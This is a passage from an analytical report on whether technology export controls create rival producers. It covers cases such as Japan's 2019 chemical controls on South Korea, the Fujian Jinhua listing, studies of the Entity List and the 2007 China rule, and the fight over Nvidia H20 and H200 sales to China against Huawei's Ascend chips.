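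Sixteen months after the ban, another Chinese machine took first place. Sunway TaihuLight, built by a different organisation from Tianhe-2, was almost three times as fast and used 40,960 processors of Chinese design. It was probably not a response to the ban, although commentators often present it as one. Sixteen months is too short to design a new processor, manufacture tens of thousands of copies and assemble them into a working supercomputer, and an earlier Sunway machine had already run on Chinese processors in 2011. The ban may have brought the project more money or attention, but China would have had a supercomputer with its own processors anyway.

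Tianhe-2 is a better test. The university replaced Intel's accelerators with its own Matrix-2000, and the upgraded machine entered the ranking in June 2018 at nearly twice its old speed. The replacement had taken a little over three years, and the machine still used Intel's Xeon processors. The university also had earlier experience designing processors.

Chinese designers could also still use foreign foundries. TSMC made chips for Phytium, a designer with links to the same university, until the United States put Phytium on the Entity List in 2021. The 2015 ban denied China a finished chip, but China could still get the means to make its own. Today's controls cover both, so the speed of China's recovery after 2015 is a poor guide to how fast it can replace Nvidia's chips.

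### Japan's controls on chip chemicals for South Korea

On 1 July 2019 Japan announced tighter export controls on three chemicals that South Korean companies use to make chips and displays. Hydrogen fluoride etches and cleans wafers. Photoresist is the light-sensitive film used in lithography, and the controls covered only the kind for EUV machines. Fluorinated polyimide goes into flexible screens. Japan cited failures in South Korea's handling of sensitive goods. Most of the press saw the controls as retaliation for South Korean court rulings that ordered Japanese companies to compensate wartime forced labourers.

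Japan still allowed the sales, but from 4 July exporters needed a separate licence for each contract instead of one bulk licence for many, according to Baker McKenzie's *Additional restrictions added to METI's licensing policies and procedures on exports*. Kim's (2019) *Japan OKs 1st shipment of hydrogen fluoride to S. Korea* reported that Japan had approved two shipments of photoresist and one of hydrogen fluoride gas by the end of August. The Japanese producer Morita Chemical did not receive approval to export high-purity liquid hydrogen fluoride until late December, according to Asia Business Daily's *Japan Grants Additional Permission for Hydrogen Fluoride Exports*.

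Imports of the three chemicals then diverged widely. The table shows Japan's share of South Korean imports, based on Korea International Trade Association figures in Daum News' *S. Korea's materials and components reliance on Japan declined across the board*.

| Chemical | July 2018 – June 2019 | July 2019 – June 2020 | July 2020 – May 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hydrogen fluoride | 42.9% | 9.0% | 14.0% |
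| Photoresist | 92.9% | 86.8% | 84.9% |
| Fluorinated polyimide | 93.0% | 92.4% | 94.2% |

South Korea's imports of chipmaking-grade hydrogen fluoride from Japan fell from $66.9 million in 2018 to $11.1 million in the first eleven months of 2021, according to customs figures in Asia Business Daily's *Due to the semiconductor boom... Japan's hydrofluoric acid imports increased again*. *The Impact of Export Controls on International Trade* (Makioka and Zhang, 2024) estimates that the controls cut Japan's exports of the chemical to South Korea by 96.8 per cent in the third quarter of 2019. The estimate is based on comparing these exports with Japan's exports of related products and with its sales to other countries.

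South Korea's total imports of hydrogen fluoride barely changed, because it bought more from Taiwan and the United States. Even before the dispute, it was buying more from China than from Japan. Domestic production also grew. Soulbrain, which supplies Samsung and SK Hynix, was already building a plant to match Japanese purity when the controls began, and later doubled its planned output. SK Materials started making the high-purity gas, according to ETNews. Within a year the Japanese producers had lost most of the South Korean market, and they never fully recovered it. By 2022 Japan's share was down to 7.7 per cent, according to Asia Business Daily's *Resolving Supply Uncertainty of Photoresists with 70% Dependency Rate*.

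Photoresist was harder to replace. In August 2019 the Japanese market leader, Tokyo Ohka Kogyo, said a new resist takes up to two years to develop, and a Citigroup analyst quoted by Taipei Times (2019) thought newcomers could not match Japan's decades of experience. South Korea's first alternative was still partly Japanese, because Samsung bought EUV photoresist from a Belgian joint venture between the Japanese company JSR and the research institute imec. Makioka and Zhang estimate that the controls raised the value of South Korea's photoresist imports from Belgium about tenfold, from less than $4 million in 2018, mostly because South Korea was buying a much more expensive kind.

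Makioka and Zhang found no clear fall in Japan's photoresist exports to South Korea, but even a complete halt in the controlled grade, EUV photoresist, could have been hard to detect because it made up less than 1 per cent of the customs category by weight. Japan began approving photoresist exports within weeks and restored three-year bulk licences for some sales in December 2019. South Korean companies therefore had less need to replace Japanese photoresist than Japanese hydrogen fluoride.

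Some of the change would have come without the dispute. Japan's share of South Korea's imports of all materials and components had already fallen from 28 per cent in 2003 to 17.8 per cent in 2016. Photoresist shows the change more clearly because dependence on Japan had been so high. Japan's share fell from 93.2 per cent in 2018 to 65.4 per cent in 2024 (SemiMedia, 2025). By then, South Korean suppliers such as Dongjin Semichem had developed their own products, and the American company DuPont had decided to make photoresist in South Korea.

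Asia Business Daily's *Japan Unlocks Three Key Semiconductor Materials* reports that the controls ended in March 2023, when South Korea agreed to withdraw its complaint at the World Trade Organization. South Korean companies kept their new suppliers, so a measure that mostly added paperwork permanently reduced Japan's leverage. For hydrogen fluoride, this happened within months.

### Soviet computers and Fujian Jinhua

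Soviet engineers designed a fast, original computer, the BESM-6, in the 1960s. But at the end of that decade, the Soviet government and its Eastern European allies decided to copy IBM's System/360, which IBM had announced in 1964. Copying it would let them run the large stock of programs written for it. The first copies appeared in the early 1970s, when IBM was already selling the System/360's successor.

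Soviet chipmakers also copied Intel's processors and fell behind in the same way. An engineer can take a chip apart and trace its circuits, but cannot learn from it how to make millions of them with few defects. That takes very pure materials, precise machines and long practice, and each new generation of Western chips raised the standard. Western governments coordinated controls on these goods through a committee called CoCom. Soviet buyers evaded some of the controls, and in 1983 West German and Swedish customs officers seized advanced American computers on their way to the Soviet Union. The goods that got through gave Soviet engineers models to copy, but not a reliable supply of machines or anyone to service them.

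Marks (2023), in *Can Export Controls Win a New Cold War*, credits the controls with an important part in the West's success, but notes that the Soviet bloc had largely cut itself off from Western trade by choice. Under central planning, factories had output targets to meet and little competition, and there was no large consumer market to pay for each new generation of chips. The Soviet Union would therefore probably have lagged even without controls. China, by contrast, makes most of the world's electronics and has been among the largest customers for foreign chipmaking machines.

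Denial worked much faster against Fujian Jinhua, a state-backed company that was about to start making DRAM at a new plant costing more than $5 billion. Micron had accused Jinhua and its Taiwanese partner, UMC, of stealing its technology. In October 2018 BIS added Jinhua to the Entity List, citing the threat to American suppliers of memory for military systems. Engineers from the American toolmakers left the plant within days, and UMC suspended work on the project. Jinhua could not bring its machines into full production, and within months it had almost stopped operating.

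No other supplier could fill the gap. Jinhua needed American tools for many steps and had no experience of running a memory plant on its own. Tokyo Electron, the obvious Japanese alternative for some of the tools, said in 2019 that it would not supply Chinese companies that Washington had blacklisted. A US judge acquitted Jinhua of the theft charges in 2024, but by then it had missed more than five years in an industry that replaces its products every two or three years.

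The denial worked against Jinhua but did not keep China out of DRAM production. China had another large DRAM project, CXMT, which BIS did not put on the Entity List at the time. CXMT began production in 2019 with foreign tools and is now the world's fourth-largest DRAM maker. With Jinhua gone, CXMT also had one fewer domestic competitor for engineers, subsidies and customers. If the aim was to protect Micron from Chinese competition, the listing at most delayed that competition.

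### What separates the two groups

| What the target lost | Other sources at the time | Time to replace | What else affected the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| US satellites (China, 1999) | Europe and Israel | Almost none from abroad; about a decade for a reliable Chinese model | Telecoms crash, strong dollar, state support for rivals |
| Cray supercomputer (India, 1980s) | British processors | About 3 years | Industry-wide move to parallel machines |
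| Intel chips for Tianhe-2 (China, 2015) | Foreign foundries for Chinese designs | About 3 years, in part | Earlier Chinese processor programmes |
| Hydrogen fluoride (South Korea, 2019) | China, Taiwan, the United States, local firms | Less than a year | A Korean plant already under construction |
| EUV photoresist (South Korea, 2019) | A half-Japanese venture in Belgium | Dependence still high after 5 years | Quick return of Japanese licences |
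| Western computers and chip tools (Soviet Union) | Smuggling | Never caught up | Central planning and isolation |
| US chip tools and support (Jinhua, 2018) | No full set without US firms | Not replaced in time | Growth of CXMT |

Where restrictions backfired, the target could buy the hardest part from someone else. China bought whole satellites in Europe, and India bought British processors and only had to connect them. Jinhua and the Soviet Union, however, lost access to the machines and materials needed to make chips. Production requires hundreds of these to work together, so a buyer that replaces nine-tenths of them still cannot make a chip.

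Hydrogen fluoride and photoresist make the cleanest comparison because Japan imposed export controls on both against South Korea on the same day. South Korea had several sources of hydrogen fluoride and almost none of photoresist, and it replaced hydrogen fluoride far sooner. The comparison is still imperfect because Japan also delayed hydrogen fluoride exports for longer, which may have sped up the replacement.

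The target's own industry also matters. Samsung and SK Hynix could test a new chemical on their production lines and promise large orders if it worked. Soviet chipmakers had no such customers. China now does, as South Korea did, but the products it needs to replace, especially in lithography, are closer to what Jinhua lacked. The warning from the satellite case therefore applies mainly to products that allied companies can supply, and much less to EUV machines.

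These seven cases are not a random sample, so they cannot be used to estimate how often denial backfires. Failed denial is easier to find because a successful rival has products and a market share, and the companies that lost business to it have reason to publicize the loss. When denial works, no successful rival emerges. Few people outside the memory industry remember Jinhua, and smaller firms that abandoned projects because they could not get a licence left even less of a record.

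The resulting bias can be large. Suppose governments impose 40 denials and 8 of them create a serious rival. If historians remember 7 of those 8 but only 3 of the other 32, then 7 of the 10 famous cases are backfires, although the true rate is 20 per cent. These numbers are invented, but a reader could not tell from a list of well-known cases whether the true rate was 20 per cent or 70.

Successes are also easy to miscount. A control may get credit for holding back a target that could not have caught up anyway, as was perhaps true of the Soviet Union. The restrictions on Jinhua looked like a clear success in 2019, but less so now that CXMT sells memory around the world. A fairer test would take every company or product that a government restricted in a given period, regardless of outcome, and compare each with similar ones that it did not restrict.

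## What statistical studies of export controls have found

In June 2007 BIS began requiring licences for certain exports to China that had not previously needed them, if the exporter knew the goods were for military use. Its 2006 draft had covered 77 customs categories, but after industry comments and a review with other agencies, BIS dropped 18 and controlled the other 59. Unlike famous cases of denial, this rule provides a comparison group, the 18 categories of products that the government nearly restricted.

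### The 2007 China rule

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries*, used a method called difference-in-differences to compare Chinese companies that had imported any of the 59 controlled products before 2007 with companies that had imported only the dropped ones. The second group's growth serves as an estimate of how much the first group would have grown without the rule. If, for example, patent applications rose from 10 to 18 a year in the first group and from 10 to 14 in the second, the estimated effect would be 8 − 4 = 4 applications a year. This is valid only if the two groups would have followed parallel trends without the rule. Nobody can check that for the years after the rule, but R&D and patenting did move in parallel before it.

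| | Share of companies before 2007 | Effect on that share | Effect on the amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Importing controlled goods from the US | 27% | −18 points | −89.5% |
| Importing them from any country | 53% | −10 points | −55.4% |
| Spending on R&D | 32% | +3.6 points | +49.1% |
| Applying for patents | 12% | +2.8 points | +41.3% |

Imports from other countries did not rise to fill the gap. One reason may be that BIS considered foreign availability when it chose which products to drop.

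The percentages in the last column are less reliable than the changes in share. Most companies reported no R&D in a typical year, and with so many zeros the percentages depend partly on the unit in which spending is recorded. The changes in share do not depend on the unit, and they are modest. About one company in 28 did R&D that it would not otherwise have done. When Liu and colleagues matched each affected company with one of similar size, growth and research history, patenting still rose clearly, but the effect on R&D spending was no longer statistically significant.

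The study's largest figure is for Chinese suppliers of the controlled goods, whose patent applications in the controlled technologies rose by 361 per cent relative to suppliers of the dropped goods. The increase was from a low base, from about 2 applications a year per 100 suppliers to about 9. These suppliers' total patenting and R&D spending did not change significantly.

The way Liu and colleagues identified these suppliers could also inflate the result. They used tax invoices, which were available only from 2014, seven years after the rule. A company that learned to make a controlled product in 2010 and won customers with it would count as an affected supplier, while one that tried and failed would not. However, the increase does begin in 2007, the year of the rule.

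A patent application shows that a company tried something new, but not that it can make the product reliably at a competitive price. The totals also include utility patents, which China granted without a full examination. Liu and colleagues found a similar increase in invention patents that the patent office later granted, so the rise was not limited to applications and unexamined patents. But the affected companies' sales fell by 3.4 per cent relative to the comparison group, so any new inventions did not fully make up for the lost imports.

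China's 2006 push for self-sufficiency in chips could also explain the increase in patenting. Electrical machinery, including semiconductors, was the largest category of controlled goods, while the dropped goods were mainly other machinery and optical instruments. If new state support favoured electronics, companies that imported electronics would have patented more even without the rule. The main estimates adjust for trends in each county but not in each industry.

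The 2007 goods also had little in common with an EUV machine. BIS had considered them safe enough to sell to China without a licence, and still allowed such sales for civilian use. A Chinese company that lost access to one of these goods could keep buying the foreign machines, components and expertise it needed to develop a replacement, whereas the chip controls since 2022 restrict many of those inputs at once. The study is therefore better evidence about ordinary electronic components than about lithography.

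### Chinese companies on the Entity List

Studies of BIS's lists of restricted buyers cover measures closer to today's. Crosignani and colleagues used a database of supplier relationships to compare restricted Chinese companies with unrestricted ones, from three years before the restriction to three years after. The restricted companies lost American suppliers but formed more new relationships with Chinese ones, and their total number of suppliers barely changed.

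The database records whether two companies do business, but not the volume or quality of that business. A chipmaker that loses Applied Materials as a supplier and gains a small Chinese toolmaker is counted as having the same number of suppliers as before.

Company accounts suggest that the replacements were often inadequate. In *Effects of U.S. Export Controls on Chinese Firms*, Albertson, Howard and Sarzosa (2026) estimate that being placed on the Entity List cut a company's revenue by 58 per cent, its workforce by 33 per cent and its total assets by 36 per cent, on average over the following five years. They found no significant effect on the solvency ratio, an indicator of bankruptcy risk, so the companies seem to have shrunk rather than failed.

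Only 149 of the 1,227 Chinese entities on the list had enough data, including at least three years of accounts after listing. This excludes companies that closed quickly, which makes the harm look smaller. But Albertson and colleagues could not see whether a listed company had moved business to a new affiliate, which would make the harm look larger. The average company in the sample employed about 640 people, so the results are a poor guide to much larger companies such as Huawei or SMIC.

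The fall in assets may also explain why studies disagree about R&D. Several earlier studies found that listed companies spent more on R&D relative to their total assets. Hayakawa and Yang (2025), in *Technology Sanction and Firm R&D*, examined R&D spending and assets separately, using data from 2015 to 2022 and matching listed companies with similar unlisted ones. Assets fell, while R&D spending did not change significantly. A company that spends 5 million yuan on R&D and has assets of 100 million has a ratio of 5 per cent. If its assets shrink to 80 million, the ratio rises to 6.25 per cent even though R&D spending is unchanged.

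Hayakawa and Yang also grouped companies by BIS's licensing policy towards them. Companies subject to case-by-case review built up inventories, probably because they expected stricter rules. Those facing a presumption of denial received more government subsidies, which may have paid for research they would otherwise have cut. Neither group significantly increased its R&D.

Huawei increased its research spending from 101.5 billion yuan in 2018, the year before the United States added it to the Entity List, to 161.5 billion in 2022. An average over many companies can hide the response of the most important one, and the argument that denying technology builds up rivals would be correct even if only one or two rivals succeeded.

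R&D increased after the 2007 rule but, on average, not after companies were put on the Entity List. One possible reason is that importers in 2007 lost a few inputs and very little revenue, so they could still afford to look for alternatives, whereas a listed company may lose half its business. That would fit Gregory Allen's view that half measures provoke the strongest response. But the studies of the two policies cover different companies, periods and products, so comparing them can't show whether this explanation is right.

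### Suppliers in third countries

Crosignani and colleagues found that non-American companies already selling to the restricted Chinese buyers earned more revenue after the restrictions. The effect was stronger for suppliers in countries allied with the United States, which are more likely to make comparable products. Their profits also rose, but not by a statistically significant amount.

In *Throwing sand in the chips*, a study for the European Commission, Bonnet, Ciani and Zaurino (2026) looked for the same effect in semiconductor trade. They used monthly data on exports of 32 product types from seven economies, from 2017 to August 2024. The study covers four rounds of US controls between 2020 and 2023 that applied to China as a whole, and excludes controls aimed at named companies. For each exporter, they compared sales of controlled products to China with sales of the same products elsewhere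 and with sales of uncontrolled chip products to China.

US chip exports to China fell by about 22 per cent, though this estimate is only weakly significant. Other countries' exports of chipmaking equipment to China rose by 66 per cent, or roughly $11.5 billion a year. The increase was 139 per cent for the European Union, 94 per cent for Singapore and 65 per cent for Japan. Taiwan was the exception, with its equipment exports to China falling by 38 per cent and its chip exports by 26 per cent. Bonnet and colleagues attribute these declines to Taiwan's close ties with American companies.

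US equipment exports to China did not fall significantly. Trade statistics count exports by where they ship from, so part of Singapore's increase was probably sales by American toolmakers with factories there. The $11.5 billion is therefore not a measure of the sales that American toolmakers lost to foreign competitors.

Another possible explanation for the rise in equipment exports is that Chinese factories bought Dutch and Japanese machines early to get ahead of those countries' own restrictions, whether or not they had lost access to American machines. Exports rose most strongly from about eight months after a new control. For the October 2022 rules, that was mid-2023, when Japan and the Netherlands were introducing their restrictions.

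China was also building many new chip factories at the time, and Bonnet and colleagues could not fully separate the resulting demand from the effect of the controls, because both involved the same products going to the same country in the same months. When they allowed for changes in Chinese demand for broader product groups, the estimated increase fell from 66 to about 37 per cent. Even so, the result clearly differs from that of 2007. Chipmakers that expected to lose American tools were able to turn to strong European and Japanese suppliers and did so.

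### Costs to American companies

When BIS restricted a Chinese company, its American suppliers' shares fell over the next 20 days by 2.5 per cent more than general market movements would explain. Crosignani and colleagues put the average loss in market value at $857 million per supplier, or about $130 billion for all 156. CSIS's *Collateral Damage* attributes this fall to the October 2022 chip controls, but the estimate pools 250 events between 2010 and 2022 and covers suppliers in many industries. A share price reflects what investors expect a company to earn over many years, so the $130 billion is not an annual loss. Those expectations can also change. CSIS notes that an index of the 30 largest American-listed chip companies dropped by 8 per cent after the October 2022 announcement and later recovered.

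The suppliers' revenue fell by 8.6 per cent and their employment by 6.6 per cent relative to similar companies. Over three years, they found no significant number of replacement customers in the United States or allied countries. They also ended more relationships with Chinese customers that BIS had not restricted, perhaps because they feared that these customers would resell the goods or be restricted next. They did not significantly cut investment in plant and equipment.

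More American companies are now exposed to such losses. *CTRL+EXP+DEL* (2026), a US Census Bureau working paper, finds that the share of American exports subject to controls doubled between 2010 and 2024.

Estimates of how export controls affect American chip research seem to conflict. In ITIF's model, American chipmakers lose $77 billion in sales in the first year and cut R&D by $14 billion, about a quarter. CSIS's *Did U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Harm Innovation?* finds no substantial evidence of harm.

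ITIF's figures are for complete decoupling, which goes far beyond what the United States has imposed. ITIF also models a milder case in which the Entity List costs American chipmakers 10 per cent of their Chinese sales, or $7.7 billion, and their R&D falls by about $1.4 billion from a total of $56 billion. In both cases, ITIF assumes that companies always spend 17.7 per cent of revenue on research. The 10 per cent is also an assumption, so even the milder case does not measure what the existing controls have cost.

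CSIS compared actual R&D spending at chip companies that had told investors the controls affected them with spending at companies that had not. It looked at 30 companies over the two years before and after each measure. After the 2019 restrictions on Huawei, R&D spending grew by about 30 per cent in both groups. After the October 2022 controls, it grew by 68 per cent at the companies that had reported being affected and 27 per cent at the others.

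This comparison can't show that the 2022 controls were harmless, let alone helpful. The controls targeted AI chips and the tools for making them, and demand for AI chips rose sharply soon afterwards. The affected companies were therefore bound to grow faster than the rest, as CSIS points out. The comparison doesn't show how much their R&D would have grown without the controls, which might have been 60 per cent or 80 per cent.

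Both organisations could therefore be right. A company can lose billions of dollars of Chinese sales and still spend more on research if its sales elsewhere are growing strongly. The danger to American research would be greater in a slump, or if the controls approached the complete ban that ITIF models.

### China's rare-earth quotas of 2010

In 2010, after a territorial dispute with Japan, China tightened its own limits on rare earth exports. World prices rose to between 10 and 45 times their earlier level and stayed high for about five years. The United States challenged the limits at the World Trade Organization in 2012, and China relaxed them in 2015 after losing the case.

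Buyers responded by learning to use less. Alfaro, Fadinger and colleagues (2025), in *Trade and Industrial Policy in Supply Chains*, explain why this is likely when an input is hard to replace. Suppose a motor costs $100 to make, including $1 of rare earths. If their price rises tenfold and the manufacturer has no substitute, it must spend $10 on them. A design that halves the amount needed would have saved 50 cents a motor before the increase, but saves $5 after it. If the manufacturer could easily switch to another material, it would have much less reason to develop such a design.

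Alfaro and colleagues ranked manufacturing industries by how much they relied on rare earths and how easily they could replace them. Outside China, the more exposed industries produced a surge of patents for saving or replacing rare earths. Their exports also grew faster than those of less exposed industries in the same country. For an industry one standard deviation more exposed than average, export growth was 0.35 percentage points a year higher in 2010–2018 than before China's restrictions, which adds up to about 3 per cent over eight years. The researchers found no similar gain inside China, which had plenty of rare earths.

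They then built a model of world trade to estimate the overall effect. In the model, China gains a great deal from the restrictions and other countries lose if technology is held fixed. When companies can innovate, the other countries' losses almost disappear. That result depends on how strongly innovation responds to prices, which the researchers set to match the patenting they had observed. The model therefore shows that innovation of this size could offset the losses, but it isn't independent evidence that it did.

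These innovations reduced the need for rare earths but created little competition for China's refineries, which still gave China leverage over the United States in 2025. A target can therefore adapt well to a restriction and still depend on the country that imposed it. Similarly, Chinese AI developers could write software that needs fewer chips, which would reduce the harm from American controls without improving Huawei's chips.

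### What comparisons between companies miss

A difference-in-differences study measures the gap between affected and unaffected companies, so it misses anything that changes both. In a study covering 2019, for example, YMTC would count as unaffected even though it was already replacing American tools. Including its efforts in the unaffected group would make the study underestimate how much innovation the controls stimulated.

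Comparing listed companies with unlisted ones can also overstate a control's effect. Suppose the Chinese government responds to a control by moving 10 engineers from an unlisted company to a listed one. The listed company gains 10 and the unlisted one loses 10, so the study reports an effect of 20, although China has no more engineers than before. The extra subsidies that Hayakawa and Yang found at the most restricted companies could inflate the estimate in the same way if the money would otherwise have gone to other companies.

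The best-supported causal finding is that a control reduces the target's purchases of the restricted American goods. The 2007 rule's effect on patenting is also fairly well established, because the dropped products provide a credible comparison. The evidence that controls caused the later increase in foreign equipment sales is weaker, because Chinese demand was already rising. The evidence on American chip research is also weaker, because the effect of controls is hard to separate from that of the AI boom.

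None of these designs can estimate whether the controls will lead China to make its own advanced accelerators sooner. That would require comparing Huawei and SMIC with similar companies that the United States did not restrict, and no such companies exist.

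## China's AI chip market since 2022

Nvidia has lost most of its lead in China's accelerator market, and Huawei has gained the most share. Bernstein estimates that Nvidia's share of sales fell from 66 per cent in 2024 to 40 per cent in 2025. In May 2026 Nvidia's Jensen Huang said it was zero. This market is the main current test of the claim that export controls build up rival producers. The result depends partly on what the figures include and partly on how much of the change Beijing caused.

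### What the market shares count

IDC counts accelerators by unit, whatever their price or power.

| Supplier | Units, 2025 | Share | Units, first half of 2026 | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 2,200,000 | 55% | 678,000 | 34% |
| Huawei | 812,000 | 20% | 572,000 | 28% |
| T-Head (Alibaba's chip unit) | 265,000 | 7% | about 140,000 | 7% |
| Cambricon | 116,000 | 3% | about 100,000 | 5% |
| Kunlunxin (Baidu's chip unit) | 116,000 | 3% | about 80,000 | 4% |
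| Hygon | 83,000 | 2% | about 60,000 | 3% |
| Whole market | about 4,000,000 | | 2,008,000 | |

The 2026 figures come from The Standard (2026). The 2025 figures come from Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market* (2026), which credits them to the Chinese news site Guancha, though they appear to belong to the same IDC series. AMD also sold 160,000 accelerators in China in 2025.

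IDC reports that Nvidia's shipments in the first half of 2026 were 44 per cent lower than a year earlier. This implies that Nvidia shipped about 1.2 million chips in the first half of 2025, or 64 per cent of the market. If the two sets of figures match, its share fell from 64 per cent to about 47 per cent and then to 34 per cent over three successive half-years. Huawei's shipments rose over the same period from just over 300,000 to about 500,000 and then to 572,000, so its growth had slowed by 2026.

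Huang's figure of zero is hard to reconcile with IDC's count of 678,000 Nvidia chips. He was probably referring to the data-centre accelerators that Nvidia itself sells to China under US licence. In its annual filing, Nvidia said it was "effectively foreclosed" from that market and forecast no revenue from it. IDC has not said which Nvidia products it counted, or whether it included banned chips smuggled into China.

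Smuggling alone could hardly account for so many, since the highest published median estimate for all of 2025 is about 280,000 smuggled chips. IDC's 2025 total of 2.2 million is also hard to explain, because it exceeds all the H20s that Nvidia is thought to have sold in China since 2023, even with smuggled chips added. The H20 was then the best chip Nvidia could legally sell there, so IDC's count probably includes several hundred thousand weaker cards. This would also explain why Nvidia sold 55 per cent of the units but had only 40 per cent of the market in Bernstein's figures, which measure sales value.

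TrendForce forecasts that Chinese suppliers will have nearly 90 per cent of China's high-end AI chip market in 2026, up from 45 per cent in 2025. In December 2025 it had expected about 50 per cent. It also expects Chinese companies' shipments of these chips to grow by a little over 83 per cent. Together, the forecasts imply that the Chinese share will double partly because American sales fall sharply, and that Chinese buyers as a group will get slightly fewer high-end chips than in 2025. If buyers took 100 of these chips in 2025, 45 of them Chinese, Chinese suppliers would ship about 82 in 2026. If those 82 made up 90 per cent of the market, the total would be only about 91.

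TrendForce also forecasts that foreign suppliers will have 21 per cent of China's wider AI server market in 2026, down from 34 per cent. *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China's AI chip market* (Deng, 2026) reports that chip suppliers such as Huawei and Cambricon have 56 per cent of this market. Chips that Chinese internet companies design for their own use make up the other 23 per cent.

By all these measures, Nvidia has quickly lost market share to Chinese suppliers. The number of chips Huawei ships is a better guide than its market share to whether controls build up a rival, because its share can rise without the company making more chips.

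### From the H20 to the H200

The US rules of October 2022 barred Nvidia from selling its best accelerators to China. Nvidia then made two versions for Chinese buyers, the A800 and H800, which calculated about as fast as the originals but exchanged data with other chips more slowly. It sold roughly 237,500 of them before BIS restricted them in October 2023. The next version, the H20, had about 15 per cent of the H200's arithmetic speed, but its fast memory made it good at inference (running a finished model for users). ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates that Chinese buyers took about 1.5 million H20s up to April 2025.

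That month the Commerce Department began to require a licence for the H20, and Nvidia's sales of the chip in China stopped. Geopolitechs' *Huawei Executive* notes that Nvidia sold none there in the quarter that ended in July. In July the administration lifted the ban over the objections of the Republican chairman of the House committee on China (Tom's Hardware, *U.S. legislators criticize decision to resume Nvidia H20 GPU shipments to China*, 2025). According to SemiAnalysis, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that the United States had to resume sales to get Chinese shipments of rare earths and magnets moving again. In August the US government proposed to take 15 per cent of the revenue from H20 sales in China.

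Sales did not recover, because the Chinese government intervened. By the autumn, according to IFP, Chinese regulators had banned purchases of the H20 and the RTX Pro 6000D, another downgraded Nvidia chip.

In December 2025, President Trump allowed sales to China of the H200, which IFP estimated to be almost six times as powerful as the H20. The government's fee rose to 25 per cent. Reuters' *US to allow Nvidia H200 chip shipments to China, Trump says* (2025) reports that the chips would go from Taiwan to the United States for a security review, and that the government would collect the fee there as an import tax before the chips went on to China.

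The administration justified the decision by arguing that denying chips to China builds up rival chipmakers. Trump said the sales would cut demand for Chinese chips (Reuters, *Lawmakers Press US on Nvidia H200 China Licenses*, 2025). Officials thought that selling no chips would help Huawei, and saw the H200 as a compromise between that and selling Nvidia's newest chips. A letter from the House Select Committee on China (2025) quotes press reports that give two more specific reasons. White House officials had concluded that Huawei's CloudMatrix 384, a system of 384 linked Ascend chips, performed as well as a comparable Nvidia system. They had also seen estimates that Huawei could make "a few million" Ascend 910C chips in 2026. Those estimates now look far too high, since Epoch AI (2026) expects Huawei to make about 430,000 910Cs and 1.5 million Ascend chips of all kinds.

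BIS put the decision into a rule in January 2026. The rule capped volume at 50 per cent to protect supply to American buyers. IAPS's *Assessing Outcomes of H200 Exports to China* puts the cap at 890,000 H200s. IFP estimated that the rule could allow up to a million chips in all, with about four times the computing power China could manufacture that year.

Chinese companies wanted far more than that. In November 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee published the licence records for December 2025 to May 2026, which show applications for 3.4 million chips and approvals for 879,868. The number requested was nearly as high as the number sold in all of China in 2025. Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China* (2026) lists 150,000 for Tencent, 75,000 for Alibaba and 43,000 for Baidu. Some companies may have requested more chips than they needed because they expected to get only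 part of their order.

Hardly any of the approved chips arrived. Mathur notes that the records list orders from several large buyers as "not shipped" (*Nvidia and AMD cleared for massive AI chip exports to China*, 2026). By May, about ten companies had clearance, but Nvidia had delivered nothing. In July, a Commerce Department official told the committee that shipments had started but were very few. Nvidia has since stopped shipping the H200 to China, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump administration approved nearly 900,000 Nvidia and AMD AI chip shipments* (2026).

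The United States required buyers to use the chips only inside China, but Beijing told its technology companies to keep Nvidia hardware for their operations abroad. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* (2026) describes the resulting stalemate at customs. BISI's *Trump Reverses US AI Chip Export Policy to China* reports that Beijing had told customs officers to block the H200 and had warned companies not to buy it unless they had to. Beijing made exceptions in 2026 for ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent, according to Tom's Hardware's *Investigation details how billions' worth of export-restricted Nvidia AI chips are sold* (2026).

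### How much was Washington and how much Beijing

Until the spring of 2025, US rules limited the quality of the chips that Nvidia could sell in China far more than the number. Nvidia still had about two-thirds of the market in 2024 with a deliberately weakened chip. Washington halted those sales in the second quarter of 2025. From that autumn, Beijing turned away chips that Washington was willing to let Nvidia sell.

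Licence records allow a rough estimate of how much Beijing contributed to the fall in sales. Nvidia shipped about 530,000 fewer accelerators in China in the first half of 2026 than a year earlier, although the United States had approved almost 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips. Had those chips reached their buyers by the end of June, American suppliers would have sold more chips than in the first half of 2025, and much better ones. The year-on-year fall therefore came mainly from what happened after BIS approved the sales. Washington shares the blame, since its requirement that the chips be used only in China conflicted with Beijing's own requirement. But Beijing could have waived its requirement if it wanted the chips, and it did so for only a few companies.

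US controls made it easier for Beijing to refuse Nvidia's chips, and Nvidia might have kept the market without them. The H20 is so slow that Huawei's newest chip easily beats it in arithmetic, so a Chinese company that gives up the H20 loses little except memory speed and familiar software. By giving up Nvidia's current chips, it would lose several times as much computing power per chip. The H20 ban, which was reversed after three months, also showed Chinese buyers that their supply could stop overnight.

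The H200 is a better test of Beijing's intentions because it has about twice the arithmetic speed of Huawei's best chip. Beijing still rationed it, so it was not only rejecting inferior chips. It would probably have restricted Nvidia to some extent under any US rule that barred sales of the newest chips. This record doesn't show what Beijing would have done if Washington had imposed no limits. Chinese companies would certainly have bought the chips if Beijing had let them.

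A large supply of Nvidia H200s might have affected Huawei less than either side assumes, because Huawei was still short of chips to sell. The price of its Ascend 950PR rose by about 20 per cent in 2026. The H200s would have lowered that price, but Huawei might not have lost many sales.

### What Huawei can make

Huawei expects about $12 billion in revenue from AI processors in 2026, up from $7.5 billion in 2025, on orders from companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent. Huawei's suppliers are also benefiting. SMIC's revenue in the second quarter of 2026 was 36 per cent higher than a year earlier. Cunningham (2026) reports in *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* that CXMT's shares rose nearly 500 per cent on their first day of trading and that ByteDance signed a $7 billion supply agreement with the company.

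SMIC makes Huawei's Ascend 950PR AI chip without extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, using a 7-nanometre-class process it calls N+3. This process fits about 113 million transistors on a square millimetre, compared with about 224 million for the 3-nanometre process TSMC uses for Nvidia's new Rubin chips. Epoch AI expects TSMC to keep this twofold lead in density until at least 2030, because it expects both companies to move to denser nodes at about the same pace.

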